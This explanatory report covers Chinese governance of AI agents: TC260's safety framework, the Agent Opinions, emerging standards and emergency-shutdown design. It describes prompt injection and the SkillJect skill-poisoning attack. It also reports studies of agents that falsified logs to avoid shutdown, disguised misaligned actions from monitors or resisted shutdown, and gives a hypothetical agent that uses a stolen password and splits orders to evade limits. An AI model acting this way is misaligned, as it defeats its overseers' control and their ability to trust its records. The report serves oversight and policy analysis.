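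Other changes are better evidence that the concern has grown. In the first edition, TC260 promised timely action against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. By the third, it had added threats to "human survival and development" and wanted to work towards shared guidelines on catastrophic AI risks. Loss of control now appears in all three risk categories, and a separate appendix covers managing the risks of agents. Four days before the release, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that China's AI regulator had also flagged loss-of-control risks.

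Loss of control remains one concern among many. The third edition lists "behaviour that departs from expectations" as one of 17 inherent risks, alongside poor data labelling and foreign restrictions on chip supplies. TC260 still describes promoting AI innovation as its first priority. Writing about the second edition, Sheehan and Singer expected Chinese AI regulation to keep focusing mainly on controlling politically sensitive content, even as officials paid more attention to large-scale risks.

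The people who presented the third edition to the public barely stressed loss of control. In a report by CCTV News (央视新闻), an official from the CAC's data centre called for better testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. A researcher from the CAC's academy discussed combining companies' own assessments with outside checks and inspections by regulators, and sandboxes that leave room for mistakes. Neither mentioned an AI that resists human control. The CAC's official notice didn't mention one either, though it included a promise to keep AI "safe and controllable".

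Some Chinese experts also consider the catastrophic form of the risk less urgent. In a report summarized in an earlier issue of AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that artificial general intelligence might escape control, but rated this a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considered it unlikely in the near term. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) similarly describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable.

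Official treatment of the two meanings of "loss of control" has therefore changed at different speeds. It has changed most for misbehaving agents, a danger that the first edition barely recognized and that is now treated as a model defect with reported cases. For AI that takes power from humans, the changes are a new principle and some stronger language. In the third edition, TC260 still describes escape from human control as something that "may even" happen, and lists it among the effects of AI on society.

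## How do the rules for AI agents differ from the rules for chatbots?

China's rules for chatbots mainly cover what a system may say, while its rules for agents also cover what it may do. To pass the chatbot tests, a company must show before launch that a sample of answers is acceptable. For agents, regulators also want limits on permissions, checks on tools and memory, records of each action, and monitoring while the agent works. The main chatbot rules are binding, but most of the agent rules are still policy goals, guidance or drafts.

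In the preface to the Framework's third edition, TC260 describes AI as moving from "answering questions" to "performing tasks". According to Economic Daily, Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer at MIIT, told a security conference in the summer of 2026 that agents had changed from passive question-answering tools into actors, and that the danger had grown from technical failure to "decisions out of control". China's earlier AI rules did little to address this because they dealt mostly with content, algorithms and data, as the lawyer Sarah Zhao (2026) notes in *China's new AI rules*.

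### One request, two systems

Suppose a woman in Chengdu wants a rice cooker for less than 500 yuan. If she asks a chatbot, she gets a few paragraphs comparing three models. The advice may be bad, but she loses no money until she acts on it.

If she has a purchasing agent, she can type "buy me a good rice cooker for under 500 yuan" and put her phone away. The agent looks up her address and past orders in its memory, searches several shops, reads product pages and reviews, and chooses a model. It then logs in to her account, pays, and saves the details for next time.

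The agent might mistakenly order two rice cookers or accept a paid warranty that renews every year. A seller might have hidden instructions on a product page for AI systems to buy the most expensive model, a trick known as prompt injection. If her usual card is declined, the agent might find her husband's card details in an old message and use those.

To prevent such failures, a regulator has to look at an agent's permissions and tool calls as well as what it writes. Permissions matter most, because they limit the damage even when the agent makes a mistake. If the agent can only spend from an account containing 500 yuan, it can't lose 5,000. Most of the harm happens through tool calls, the commands an agent sends to other programs such as a payment service, so a safety check has to come before the call goes through.

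An agent's memory can delay the harm from an error. A false note saved in March, such as a wrong delivery address, may do no harm until the agent uses it in June. A test that starts with an empty memory would miss this. Investigating the harm afterwards requires a log of what the agent read, which tools it used and what the user had approved.

Sampling before launch also gives a regulator less assurance about agents than about chatbots. One bad answer from a chatbot usually doesn't make the next one worse, but an agent's steps build on each other. If a purchase takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete only about 82% of purchases without a mistake. At 90% per step, this falls to about 12%. Real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, and many mistakes are harmless, so these figures are only illustrative. The regulator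 also has far more cases to test, since an agent that can choose among ten tools at each step has 100 million possible sequences of eight steps.

Chinese researchers have started to build tests that judge an agent's whole sequence of actions. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes one from the Shanghai AI Laboratory that contains 500 human-checked agent interactions involving about 1,575 different tools. The laboratory's monitoring system is meant to identify where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow.

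### Which decisions belong to the user?

The main official text on agents is the Agent Opinions of 8 May 2026. Of its 38 numbered clauses, ten concern safety and governance, and 19 describe uses the government wants to encourage, from power dispatching to preparing court documents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), which includes a full English translation, sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

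The Opinions define an agent without setting a minimum level of autonomy or a threshold for computing power or capability. The definition therefore covers both the rice-cooker agent and a frontier model that can run any program on a company's servers.

Clause 6 deals with who decides. The agencies want clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may take, decisions that need the user's authorization, and decisions that the agent may take autonomously. They also want the permissions needed for each kind to be clear. In the Chengdu example, a sensible division might be:

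- **Only the user:** adding a new bank card or raising the spending limit.
- **The agent, with the user's authorization:** paying for the rice cooker.
- **The agent alone:** choosing which shops to search.

This division is only an illustration, because the clause contains no examples. The clause doesn't specify whether an agent may make a payment, delete files or send an email without asking, or whether the developer, the regulator or an industry standard should set these limits. Geopolitechs expects many choices that companies once treated as ordinary product design to become regulatory questions.

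Under the same clause, users must keep "the right to know and the ultimate decision-making authority" over what agents do autonomously, and agents must stay within the user's authorization. If the woman lets the agent choose the shop, she must still be able to learn which one it chose and overrule that choice.

This is easy if she can cancel the order, but much harder if the agent has deleted a folder, sent an email or made a payment that nobody will refund. In these cases, she has a meaningful final say only if the agent asks before it acts, and then the decision is no longer autonomous. Whether an action can be undone would therefore be a natural test for which decisions the agent can make itself and which need authorization, but the agencies did not adopt it in the clause.

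Asking more often can also be a problem, because a user who gets 20 approval requests for one rice cooker will probably start tapping "yes" without reading. Zhao Jingwu, an associate professor of law at Beihang University, wrote in Legal Daily in December 2026 that some users clearly do not understand what granting a permission will lead to. He wants companies to explain the purpose and actual risk of each specific operation in simple terms.

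Shops and banks also need a technical way to check what a user has approved. If an agent logs in with the user's password, the bank can't distinguish a purchase the user wanted from one they didn't. *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu and Zhu, 2025), by two Alibaba engineers, proposes a way for people to delegate specific actions to an agent so that others can verify the delegation. A payment service might then require proof that the user had approved one rice cooker for up to 500 yuan. Liu and Zhu submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the international body that develops internet standards, so it is not a Chinese rule.

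The user's final say does not protect other people from a user who wants the agent to do harm, such as a fraudster. In clause 10, the agencies separately call for stronger management to stop people from using agents for automated attacks, privacy violations, false information and online fraud.

### Watching, blocking and undoing

Clause 2 of the Opinions supports tools that can discover, intervene in, block and recover from "non-compliant" behaviour by agents. For example, a tool might discover that the purchasing agent is about to use an unfamiliar card. It could then intervene by pausing the task and asking the user, or block the payment. If the payment had already gone through, recovery might mean cancelling the order and removing the card from the agent's memory.

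The duty to stop and report illegal content in the chatbot rules is roughly equivalent to the first three steps, but recovery is new. A chatbot provider can delete a bad answer and retrain its model, but when an agent has changed something in the outside world, someone has to reverse the change.

However, clause 2 is in the part of the Opinions about building the industry's technical foundations, and companies don't break a rule if they don't install such tools. Clause 7 is similar. In it, the agencies want developers to create built-in rules and behavioural guardrails, and they suggest exploring blockchain, a type of shared record that is hard to alter, to make agents' actions traceable in important settings.

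Clause 8 lists "loss of operational control" alongside data poisoning, privacy leaks, algorithm tampering and system vulnerabilities. The agencies do not define it or describe how it might happen. Since the other four items are familiar computer security problems, the agencies probably had misbehaving or hijacked agents in mind, rather than an AI that seeks power. Their response is research into permission management, attack detection, behavioural controls and security testing for agents.

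In clause 9, the agencies ask for security across an agent's supply chain, including the models it uses, its connections to other services and its add-on tools. A Chinese-language market for such add-ons would be an obvious target. AI Safety in China reports on SkillJect, an automated attack on coding agents. It hides malicious code in the helper scripts of a "skill", a package that teaches an agent a new task. Innocent-looking instructions in the skill's documentation lead the agent to run the code. The attack succeeded 95% of the time across four language models, compared with 11% for inserting a malicious instruction directly. A company could therefore lose control of an agent it had tested thoroughly before launch if a user later installs a malicious skill.

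### Stricter treatment for sensitive sectors

The agencies want to regulate agents according to the risk of each use. Under clause 11, the CAC and the relevant sector regulators decide where agents may operate in "sensitive sectors and key industries", and can use filing, testing and product recalls in line with existing laws and standards. For lower-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, the agencies rely on companies to assess themselves, report information and follow platform and industry rules.

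Recall is new compared with the chatbot rules, which let regulators order corrections or suspend a service. In a car recall, the manufacturer has to fix or replace a defective model that customers already have. For an agent, a recall might mean switching off one tool, returning every user to an older version or withdrawing the product. The Opinions contain no procedure for any of these and don't explain how a company would recall an agent that customers have installed on their own servers and modified.

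The tiers depend on where people use an agent and what effects it might have, with no separate criterion for the capability of the underlying model. This makes sense for most products, because a weak model approving loans can do more damage than a strong one planning holidays. But it suits the most capable systems poorly, because an agent that writes office software might count as low-risk even if its model could also break into a power company's network. TC260 grades risk somewhat differently in the third edition of the Framework, using the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use.

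It isn't clear whether the rice-cooker agent counts as low-risk. Clause 22 of the Opinions encourages the use of agents for online shopping and bill payment, but the Opinions don't include these uses in their examples of low-risk fields. An agent that can spend from a bank account is also close to finance, a field that Geopolitechs expects to face much stricter requirements.

### TC260's map of agent risks

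TC260 went into more detail in a 90-page report on agent security, published in spring 2026 and summarized by AI Safety in China. The report maps 11 threats across four things an agent does: perceiving, planning, remembering and acting. Most are problems that companies already face, such as data leaks, unauthorized use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another.

Two of TC260's proposed safeguards go further. The first is to limit an agent's scope of behaviour, meaning what it can reach, and its autonomy, meaning how much it can do without asking. These can vary separately. An agent with access to every file in a company might need approval for each change, while another might work unsupervised in a single empty folder. An agent is most dangerous when it has both wide scope and high autonomy. The second safeguard is "system intervention mechanisms", which would let people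 step in.

AI Safety in China interprets these measures as a sign of some concern about humans losing control of AI. That is plausible, but a company would want both safeguards anyway to prevent an agent from deleting its customer database.

The report followed a rush of warnings about OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that attracted enormous attention in China in early 2026. TC260 had also made agent safety one of six priorities in its 2026 work plan. It now proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next one or two years. They include a basic security framework, which is listed first, and standards for testing agents, connecting them securely, coordinating several at once and classifying their uses by risk.

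In the Framework's third edition, published that September, TC260 sorted agent risks into four groups. Each one could affect the purchasing agent:

| Risk group | What TC260 has in mind | What could happen in Chengdu |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Stolen credentials, impersonation, excessive authorization | The agent uses the husband's card |
| Reasoning and planning | Misunderstood intentions, a hijacked goal, a plan that drifts off course | It treats "good" as "most expensive" after reading a seller's hidden text |
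| Tool use and execution | Hijacked or poisoned tools, false data from a tool, overload | A fake price-comparison tool sends it to a fraudulent shop |
| Memory | Distorted, contaminated or stolen memories, or keeping what it should not | It stores the card number and uses it again next month |

TC260 also explains why a flaw in a model becomes more serious when the model is part of an agent. If the agent can use the network, run programs and change files, and the sandbox or monitoring is too weak, faulty reasoning can turn directly into real operations instead of only producing a wrong answer, as it would in a chatbot.

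The Framework's Appendix 2 is a risk management framework just for agents. It takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, nearly twice as many as the other two appendices combined. TC260 also wrote separate guidelines for people who develop, deploy, operate and use AI applications. This division is important for agents because their safety depends partly on choices the developer never sees, such as which accounts an employer connects to them.

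### Can permissions and logs contain a determined agent?

Many Chinese experts are fairly confident that technical limits can contain AI agents, according to Geopolitechs. They think American scenarios of agents escaping control assume "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions". In practice, they argue, people can set quotas on computing power, cap an agent's credit, restrict its access and shut it down.

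This argument is good for an agent that stays within its limits, but weaker for one that gets around them, like the models in the Framework's examples. A credit cap enforced by a bank is hard for an agent to change. A cap that is only an instruction in settings the agent can edit offers much less protection.

Logs have the same weakness, because an agent can falsify them. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile placed ten leading models in situations where they could finish a task only by doing something malicious, according to a summary by AI Safety in China. Eight misbehaved more than 65% of the time. When an agent detected that it might be shut down, it sometimes falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. Models with stronger reasoning behaved no better, but they shifted from strategic deception to openly breaking rules and justifying it.

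These rates do not show how often agents misbehave in everyday use, because the researchers left the models no honest option except giving up. But the study does show that an agent should not be able to edit its own log. Another system has to keep the log, preferably one the agent cannot access.

Monitoring is also difficult because agents can disguise what they are doing. In tests by a team at Fudan University, also reported in AI Safety in China, weaker agents tended to cause harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised misaligned actions as legitimate behaviour. A tool that looks for unusual activity would be better at catching the weaker agents. This is a problem for the Opinions, because detecting abnormal behaviour is one of the main tools the agencies want to develop.

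### Which standards are coming?

The Opinions and the Framework leave most technical details to standards. Several of these standards are in progress, but only one of the national standards projects for agents in general is mandatory.

The state standards authorities approved a project to draft *Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications* (智能体应用安全基本要求) in July 2026, and the CAC is in charge of it. China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT lead the drafting, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News. The newspaper lists information leaks, uncontrolled permissions, misuse of tools and departures from the user's intentions among the risks that make the requirements necessary. The drafters are supposed to turn broad red lines into requirements that testers can check. Regulators could then use these requirements to decide which products may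 enter the market.

The project still seemed to be at the drafting stage in early December 2026, with no public draft. Companies therefore can't yet test their agents against the standard, and nobody outside the drafting group can know whether it will require a way to interrupt a running task.

The standard also applies only to agents offered to the public. It would clearly cover the rice-cooker agent, but it might not cover agents that run a factory, or those that a laboratory uses internally to write code and train its next model. The chatbot rules have the same gap, but it is more serious for agents because they can do damage without having any public users.

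*Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), written by China Mobile engineers, proposes 55 measures in four broad areas. Testers would examine the agent both at rest and in operation, and attack it to see how it responds. These tests would be very different from the chatbot tests. The paper is another proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a draft of the mandatory standard, but it suggests what one of the lead drafters thinks an agent test should involve.

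On 29 July 2026, Chinese cybersecurity standard setters also published draft safety requirements for how agents interact with each other and with outside tools, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026). Suppose the purchasing agent negotiates with a shop's sales agent, which then books a delivery through a courier's agent. The woman in Chengdu authorized only her own agent. The shop's agent needs her address but not her purchase history, and the courier's agent should not be able to charge her card. If each agent accepts requests from the one before it without checking them, a single compromised agent could misuse permissions all along the chain.

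The draft is separate from the guidance on connecting agents that the standards authorities published in June. Zhao Yining's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* (2026) lists the guidance's seven parts: overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, descriptions of what agents can do, finding other agents, interaction, and tool use. The guidance is mainly meant to let agents from different companies work together. It also gives them identity accounts and credentials that others can check, according to 祝, who covered its launch for the business news outlet Yicai. More than 70 organizations worked on it, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and the security company 360, according to Ziniu News' *首个智能体互联国家标准发布，360深度参与标准制定* (2026).

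An identity code would help investigators find out whose agent made a purchase, but not whether the purchase was a good idea or whether the user had wanted it.

Other bodies are also writing standards. The China Software Industry Association's *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025), a voluntary association standard, took effect in October 2025, seven months before the Agent Opinions. The technology site DoNews reported that by October 2026 MIIT had consulted on plans for industry standards covering agent interfaces and the security of the Model Context Protocol, a common method of connecting models to tools and data. Because these projects overlap, a company building an agent may struggle to tell which one its regulator will care about.

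### What the two providers have to do

The companies behind the chatbot and the purchasing agent share many duties. The table assumes that both offer generated text to the public and fall under the filing system. The right-hand column shows what the Agent Opinions add for the agent. These additions are goals the agencies have set for policy and industry, so they are not yet direct legal duties.

| Stage | Duties for both | Additional expectations for the agent |
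|---|---|---|
| Before launch | File the service, or register it if it uses a filed model; assess the safety of its output | Self-assessment for lower-risk uses; filing and testing as an agent in sensitive sectors |
| When the user gives an instruction | Prevent illegal output; respond to illegal use | Separate the user's decisions from the agent's; stay within the user's authorization |
| When the system uses a tool | No specific duty in the chatbot rules | Secure the connections and add-ons; manage permissions |
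| While it works | Stop and remove illegal content | Detect, interrupt and block improper actions |
| Afterwards | Correct the model and report illegal content | Trace what the agent did in key settings; recover from the failure; possible recall in sensitive sectors |

If the agent came preinstalled on a phone, its maker would also have to meet MIIT's new requirements for network approval. These requirements have legal force and are an exception to the pattern in the table.

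Under the filing system, a company could build a purchasing agent on someone else's filed chatbot and go through only the easier registration process, even though the agent can spend money and the chatbot can't. The chatbot's full review would have covered the model's answers, but nobody would necessarily have tested how the agent handles a bank card. An agent that generates very little text might even fall outside the filing system, which is for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people.

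Regulators seem to be aware of the gap. In October 2026, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Communist Party body that oversees internet policy, issued a national informatization plan with targets for 2030, according to Xinhua. Zhao Jingwu says the plan includes improving assessment and filing for agents, on-device models and services that imitate human interaction. He argues that the existing duties to assess risks, handle emergencies and file algorithms may not cover everything that can go wrong with an agent, such as a user granting too many permissions or a third party planting malicious text on a web page. Zhao wants companies to keep logs and audit agents' behaviour, partly because it is otherwise hard to prove who caused the damage.

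### Conduct rules on top of content rules

China is adding rules on conduct to its rules on content, and there is little sign that it wants to replace the content rules. The purchasing agent still writes messages, recommends products and summarizes reviews, so it can break the content rules as easily as a chatbot can.

The Agent Opinions contain content rules. In clause 5, the agencies want agents' behaviour to comply with "mainstream societal values", and they propose using institutions that already have experience reviewing content to help ensure this. In clause 28, they encourage news publishers and online platforms to use agents to moderate content and guide public opinion, which also makes agents a new tool for controlling what people read.

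The filing system also keeps growing, with the Cyberspace Administration of China adding 133 generative AI services to its list in September and October 2026 and local offices registering another 224 applications. If the informatization plan leads to a filing process for agents, it will probably build on this system's forms, provincial reviewers and public lists. That would be quicker than starting again, but officials who are used to reading chatbot answers would need to learn how to judge whether an agent can be interrupted halfway through a payment.

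The rules for chatbots are currently much stronger than the rules for agents. If the purchasing agent wrote subversive text, its provider would face clear duties under the generative AI rules and a regulator with years of experience enforcing them. If it spent 5,000 yuan without permission, the user would mostly have to rely on general law, such as contract and consumer protection law. The mandatory standard could narrow this gap if it contains firm requirements on permissions and intervention.

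The requirement that a person be ready to step in may be weakened, judging by another recent rule. In December 2025, the CAC published draft rules for AI companions that would have required a person to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user was considering suicide. The final version of April 2026 replaced this with a duty to "take necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. AI Safety in China attributes such changes to the difficulty of meeting the original requirements at scale. Companies running millions of agents could make the same objection.

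## What emergency shutdown mechanisms do the documents call for?

Chinese policymakers and standards drafters have called for circuit breakers, one-click control, tools that block an agent's actions, and human control over final decisions. They have written much less about how these measures should work. The documents' main clauses set no thresholds or response times, and they rarely specify who may stop a system.

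### What the clauses ask for

TC260 gave the clearest instruction in the second edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025. To counter loss of control, it suggested "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations", in a passage that Sheehan and Singer quote. A circuit breaker can trip automatically, so it can deal with a problem that moves too fast for people to follow, while one-click control lets a person who notices a problem respond even if no engineer predicted it.

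It is unclear what counts as an extreme situation. An AI that copied itself to outside servers would surely qualify, but an agent that overspent by 5,000 yuan probably wouldn't, even though its owner would want to stop it.

The first principle in the same edition's appendix on trustworthy AI is that people keep the final decision "at critical stages". This is broader than an emergency stop, which is needed only to interrupt an action. A person can also keep the final say by approving an action beforehand or reversing it afterwards.

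"Critical stages" could refer to stages in a system's life, such as training and release, in which case a company would need someone with the power to halt a training run. It could also refer to steps in a task, and then a company might comply by having an employee approve large payments.

*Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes the appendix as mandating both ultimate human control and "value alignment", making an AI act in line with human values. "Mandating" is too strong for a voluntary document, but the combination makes sense because alignment should make an emergency stop unnecessary, and human control is the backup if alignment fails. Jiang also quotes Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who saw a "major leap" from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

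In the third edition, TC260 kept an appendix with the same title. Under its principle on preventing loss of control, it also called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, so that AI always remains under human control. Monitoring and warnings matter because people need to know when to shut a system down. TC260 now treats a model that refuses instructions as defective, which suggests that developers are partly responsible for making systems stoppable. Companies should also be able to discover, locate and deal with problems, according to a CCTV News report on the release.

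In addition to the blocking and recovery tools in clause 2, the Agent Opinions call for people and machines to work together to review, intercept and block agents' actions (clause 10, translated by Geopolitechs). TC260's report on agent security proposes "system intervention mechanisms", according to AI Safety in China.

*人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a guide for industry from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), advises companies to assess the risk and start an emergency response when an AI system undergoes a major change. This unusual trigger would cover an update that gave an agent new tools, but it might not cover an unchanged system that suddenly began to misbehave.

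### The parts of a circuit breaker

A circuit breaker has six parts: a signal, a threshold, a trigger, a scope, a safe state and conditions for restarting. China's stock market used a simple one for four trading days in January 2016. Its signal was the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies' shares, and its threshold was a move of 5%. The trigger was automatic and the scope was the whole stock market. The safe state was a pause in trading, and trading restarted after 15 minutes. If the index moved by 7%, trading ended for the day.

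A circuit breaker for an AI agent might monitor the money the agent spends, the servers it contacts or the passwords it uses. These are better signals than the model's own account of its reasoning, because a circuit breaker that relied on that account might never trip. According to 虎嗅网's *AI突破“控制门槛”比AGI何时到来更关键* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could shorten or adjust its visible reasoning in adversarial tests.

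The threshold can be a total, such as 100,000 yuan of spending in an hour, or a single event. One attempt to use someone else's password is enough to justify a pause, but one large order may be normal. Software, a person or both can trigger the pause. For example, software could pause the agent at once, and a person could then decide whether it should continue.

The safe state is what the system does after it halts. A chatbot can display an error message, but a robot arm that loses power may drop whatever it is carrying. Petronella Tech's *From Table Stakes to Tabletop*, a guide from an IT company, describes some intermediate states. A company could turn off an agent's tools but let it keep answering simple questions, or send users to prepared answers. For finance and healthcare, the guide recommends blocking uncertain responses and passing them to a person, which requires someone to be on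 duty.

Restarting an agent too early can repeat the accident. Someone should first find out why the breaker tripped, fix the cause and check the agent's memory for false information. The Agent Opinions don't specify who may approve a restart.

### From one action to every copy

A stop can apply to anything from a single payment to every copy of a model. The table lists five possible scopes and the closest Chinese provision for each.

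| Scope | What the stop does | What may continue | Closest provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | Blocks a payment, deletion or message | The agent, which may try another way | Interception and blocking tools in the Agent Opinions |
| One agent | Ends its process and cancels its passwords | Orders it has already sent, and other agents it has started | "System intervention mechanisms" in TC260's agent report |
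| A hosted service | Cuts off all users of a product | The model on the company's servers | Suspension under the generative AI rules; recall of agents in sensitive sectors |
| A training run | Ends the computing job that is producing a model | Earlier saved versions of the model | The human control principle, if training is a "critical stage" |
| All copies of a model | Shuts it down at the developer, cloud providers and customers | Copies that people have downloaded | No clear provision |

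The phrase "extreme situations" suggests that TC260 meant circuit breakers and one-click control for larger shutdowns. A narrower shutdown is usually better if it comes early enough, because it disrupts fewer people.

The ability to stop an AI during training could matter a great deal, since China's chatbot rules don't apply at that stage. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it had installed a "control room" in its internal research facilities that can stop a runaway agent within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *35秒内“叫停”失控的AI智能体，OpenAI部署“控制室”系统* (2026). OpenAI connects agent training, evaluation and data processing to a central service, so the control room also covers work that never reaches a customer.

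Stopping every copy of a model is the hardest part of an emergency shutdown. In the Framework's third edition, TC260 acknowledges that nobody can update or repair an open-weight model everywhere at once. Switching it off everywhere would be at least as difficult.

### An example: a hospital's purchasing agent

Suppose a hospital group in Hangzhou uses an agent to keep its pharmacies stocked. The agent may move medicine between branches and place orders of up to 50,000 yuan. A software company sells the agent and runs it on a cloud provider's servers.

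At 2:10 one morning, a branch runs low on an antibiotic, and the cheapest available order costs 80,000 yuan. The agent finds a finance manager's password in a shared folder and uses it to approve the order. This exceeds the user's authorization, contrary to clause 6 of the Agent Opinions. A monitoring tool of the kind clause 2 supports might detect this if the hospital has chosen to install one, but the Opinions don't define abnormal behaviour.

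At 2:11 a.m., the tool blocks the agent's next order. In clause 10, the agencies call for this kind of interception but don't specify whether software may act first or must wait for a person, which could make a big difference in the middle of the night.

The agent then splits its next purchase into five orders of 40,000 yuan, each below its limit. At 2:20, the hospital's duty engineer presses a button that ends the agent's process and cancels its passwords. The button is a form of one-click control, but an oversized medicine order may not count as an "extreme situation".

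It is also unclear whether the engineer should press the button. The Framework's human control principle gives people the final say, but in this case those people could work for the hospital, the software company or the cloud provider. The hospital can cancel the passwords, the software company can withdraw the agent, and the cloud provider can shut down the server. Without a prior agreement, each might wait for the others to act.

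Stopping the agent doesn't cancel the six orders that suppliers have already received. 虎嗅网's *AI Kill Switch 法案* (2026), an article on an American shutdown bill, says the operator has to stop the model from making new plans, cut off access to it, and block the instructions it has already sent. The article argues that most discussion neglects the instructions already sent, although they often cause the irreversible damage. In Hangzhou, someone has to call the suppliers before their warehouses ship the medicine. The agencies don't specify who should do this or pay for it.

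In the morning, the software company realizes that 60 other hospitals use the same version of the agent. If regulators count hospital supply as a sensitive sector, the CAC and the health authorities could use a recall under clause 11. They would have to decide for themselves whether one incident justifies sending 60 hospitals back to manual ordering.

### What if the model resists?

Because some advanced models have interfered with a shutdown in tests, a stop that depends on the model's cooperation is unreliable.

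The main reply is that people can stop a model from outside it. An operator can cancel the agent's permissions, so that a bank or database rejects its commands. A hosting company can end the process or disconnect the server, and a data centre can halt the model by cutting off its computing power. None of these measures requires the model to obey a shutdown command. According to Geopolitechs, many of the Chinese experts who doubt catastrophic scenarios rely on such limits.

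AIR, a system from Tianjin University, takes the opposite approach. It detects incidents while an agent is working, then guides the agent in using its own tools to contain and repair the damage. It also writes new rules to prevent similar failures. AI Safety in China reports success rates above 90% for detecting incidents, repairing the damage and removing the cause. This could be very useful when an agent makes an honest mistake, but an agent working against its operators shouldn't be in charge of the repairs.

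External stops also have weaknesses. Those that rely on fixed permissions require someone to decide in advance what the agent may do, which is difficult when its tasks keep changing. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticises the Berkeley Agentic AI Profile, a set of American guidelines, on these grounds and favours checking each action in real time, including a dry run that compares what the agent intends to do with what it is approved to do.

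Attackers could also target the emergency stop itself. In the Framework's third edition, TC260 warns that flaws and backdoors in computing infrastructure, including the platforms that assign work to chips, could let an attacker hijack a training job or interrupt computation. An attacker who took over the Hangzhou hospital's emergency stop could shut down its pharmacy system without tampering with the model.

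An external stop may also come too late if the agent has copied itself elsewhere or collected passwords without anyone knowing. CAICT advises companies to limit unnecessary communication between zones of a cloud system, which would make it harder for an agent to spread. The 虎嗅网 article on the American bill recommends four layers of control: rules for the model, permissions on the platform, a final check on each action's target and amount, and an independent stop. The layers should not all depend on the same system, since an agent that broke into that system could disable them all.

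### Speed and proof

None of the clauses sets a response time. OpenAI's 35 seconds is fast for a person, but an agent that acts every two seconds could take 17 more actions before it stopped, and a hundred such agents could take 1,700. If an engineer needed ten minutes to wake up, log in and press the button, a single agent could take 300.

A single time limit for shutting down every system would make little sense, because an agent that trades shares can do more damage in a minute than one that sorts photographs can in a day. A better rule might limit the number of irreversible actions an agent can take before the shutdown takes effect.

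Thresholds could eventually come from a standard for grading AI risks. Ten days after TC260 released the second edition, it invited organizations to help draft such a standard, according to Sheehan and Singer. Once the standard exists, a company could set a lower threshold for a system with a higher risk grade.

Proving that a shutdown mechanism works is harder than installing one. In a realistic drill, testers would send the shutdown command while the agent was in the middle of a task and measure the time until its last action. They would then check that the agent's passwords no longer worked and that it hadn't left other agents running.

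A few successful drills would be weak evidence that an emergency stop is reliable. If the stop worked in all 50 drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time, a company would need about 300 successes in a row.

These figures also apply only if the system behaves the same way in a drill as in an emergency, which is doubtful if the model can detect a test. A stop outside the model has another advantage here, because cutting the power should have the same effect whether or not the model detects the drill.

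Li Yangchun, from the CAC's research academy, told CCTV News that emergency testing should take place throughout the process. That could lead to regular shutdown drills, but Li didn't say how often companies should test or what result they would need.

OpenAI has been vague about some of the same points. In September 2026 it told members of the US Congress that it was developing an automatic shutdown capability. According to 虎嗅网's essay on Astra, the company did not explain in detail which behaviour would trigger a shutdown, how it would work or who would decide.

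### The cost of a false alarm

A sensitive circuit breaker will sometimes stop a system that is working properly. Suppose the Hangzhou hospital group's agents take 100,000 actions a day, and one of them is dangerous. A monitor that always catches the dangerous action but wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000 would raise about 100 false alarms a day. If each alarm shut down the whole ordering system, the group would be better off without the monitor.

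In critical services, the shutdown itself can hurt people. A patient may miss a dose because the pharmacy's system is down, and a power company may be unable to balance its grid if it suddenly loses the software that does it. A hospital can fall back on manual ordering only if it still has staff who know how, so an emergency shutdown may become more dangerous with each year of automation.

According to the 虎嗅网 article on the American bill, an emergency stop that requires deaths or large losses comes too late to prevent the disaster, while one that responds to every anomaly may cut off essential work. The article instead proposes firm limits on particular actions, such as a maximum payment, a delay before an important operation or an independent check on anything risky. The software then only has to check whether an action is within its limit, which is much easier than determining whether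 an AI is out of control.

Fixed limits can be evaded, though. The Hangzhou agent got around its limit by splitting a purchase into smaller orders, so the limit should have applied to the total as well. The stock market's circuit breaker had a different problem in 2016. As prices approached the threshold, many investors apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped, which pushed prices down further. The breaker ended trading early on two of its four days in operation, and the authorities then suspended it.

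### Can the state press the button?

Chinese regulators can order a company to suspend a generative AI service, and the Agent Opinions support recalls in sensitive sectors. In both cases, the company carries out the suspension or recall. None of the clauses on emergency stops gives officials direct access to a company's controls, and "one-click control" doesn't necessarily mean that the government operates the control.

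The AI Kill Switch Act, which US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed in July 2026, is more explicit. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow them down, pause access to them or shut them down completely. After consulting other departments, the secretary of homeland security could order restrictions or a shutdown if an AI had caused at least ten deaths or more than $100 million in losses, or had tried to evade its shutdown mechanism. The company itself would have to carry out the order.

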